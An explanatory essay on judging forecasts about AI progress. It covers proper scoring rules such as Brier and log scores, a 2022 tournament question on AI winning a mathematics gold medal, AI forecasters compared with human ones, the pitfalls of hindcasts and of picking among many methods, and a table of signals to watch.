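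A proper scoring rule gives people their best expected score when they state what they believe. The most common is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they say 0% to look decisive, they expect 0.30.

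In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025. Because it did, their forecast scores (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84, where lower is better. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question can't show which group forecasts better, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in 12.

Brier scores also take a long time to penalize forecasters who never expect anything to change. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, someone who says 2% every year will have a slightly worse record than someone who says zero. If it happens in the fiftieth year, their total scores are still close, at 0.98 and 1.00 respectively. The logarithmic score, −ln p for the outcome that occurred, separates them much better because the penalty for giving zero probability to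 an event that happens is infinite. Forecasts of rare but important events, such as sudden breakthroughs in AI, are worth scoring both ways.

A good score on short-term questions justifies only limited trust in a long-term forecast. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views about risks later in the century. Sempere suspects that habits which help with near-term questions, such as assuming that things change slowly, may make forecasts over decades less accurate.

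AI systems can now help answer many such questions cheaply. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* discussed a podcast in which Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. By November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI had matched or beaten top human forecasters on standard questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) still found ten professionals ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but chance could easily explain the small gap. Nobody knows yet how well this skill carries over to other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if some event occurred.

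A hindcast is a quicker test. The forecaster gives a method only the data available at some past date, then scores its predictions against what came next, as Epoch AI did when it compared its eight curves. Later knowledge is hard to keep out, because people remember what happened and AI models may have been trained on text about it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that several claims of AI matching the best human forecasters were based on questions whose answers were already known, and that live tests haven't reliably reproduced those results.

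Choosing among many methods makes hindcasts look better still. Suppose 20 methods have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating a simple benchmark on each question. The chance that at least one of them beats it on all of five past questions is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. If one does, a forecaster who publishes only that method will appear to have a perfect record, but the method will still have a 50% chance on the sixth question. Forecasters should therefore report how many methods they tried and keep back the most recent data for one final test. Predictions registered before the outcome are better evidence than a hindcast with either safeguard.

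### Signals to watch

Forecasters should fill in the last column of a table like this one with their own thresholds and dates before the results arrive.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Whether leading models are improving faster or slower than before | Whether they can do messy work | A gap from the old trend that keeps growing for a year at more than one company |
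| Businesses that AI runs | Whether skill on tests carries over to messy work | The pace of progress, while there are only a few cases | Several businesses covering their costs for a year without human rescue |
| Pretraining loss, at one company on one test set | An early hint about the next generation of models | Which abilities the next models will have | A faster fall at a second company, followed by a break in the ECI |
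| Repeated forecasts from the same panel | How informed people's beliefs are changing | Independent evidence, if the panel reads the same news | A large shift among people with good scores who use different methods |
| Revenue from customers outside the AI industry | Whether people find AI worth paying for | Whether it will transform living standards | A year of growth far above or below the range written down in advance |
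| 30-year real bond yields | Whether investors expect explosive growth or extinction | When AGI will arrive, if its economic effects are slow | A rise of a percentage point or more that inflation and government borrowing don't explain |
| AI share prices and capital spending | Expected profits, and how much money there is for chips | Whether capability is still improving | A fall in spending large enough to slow the growth of computing power |
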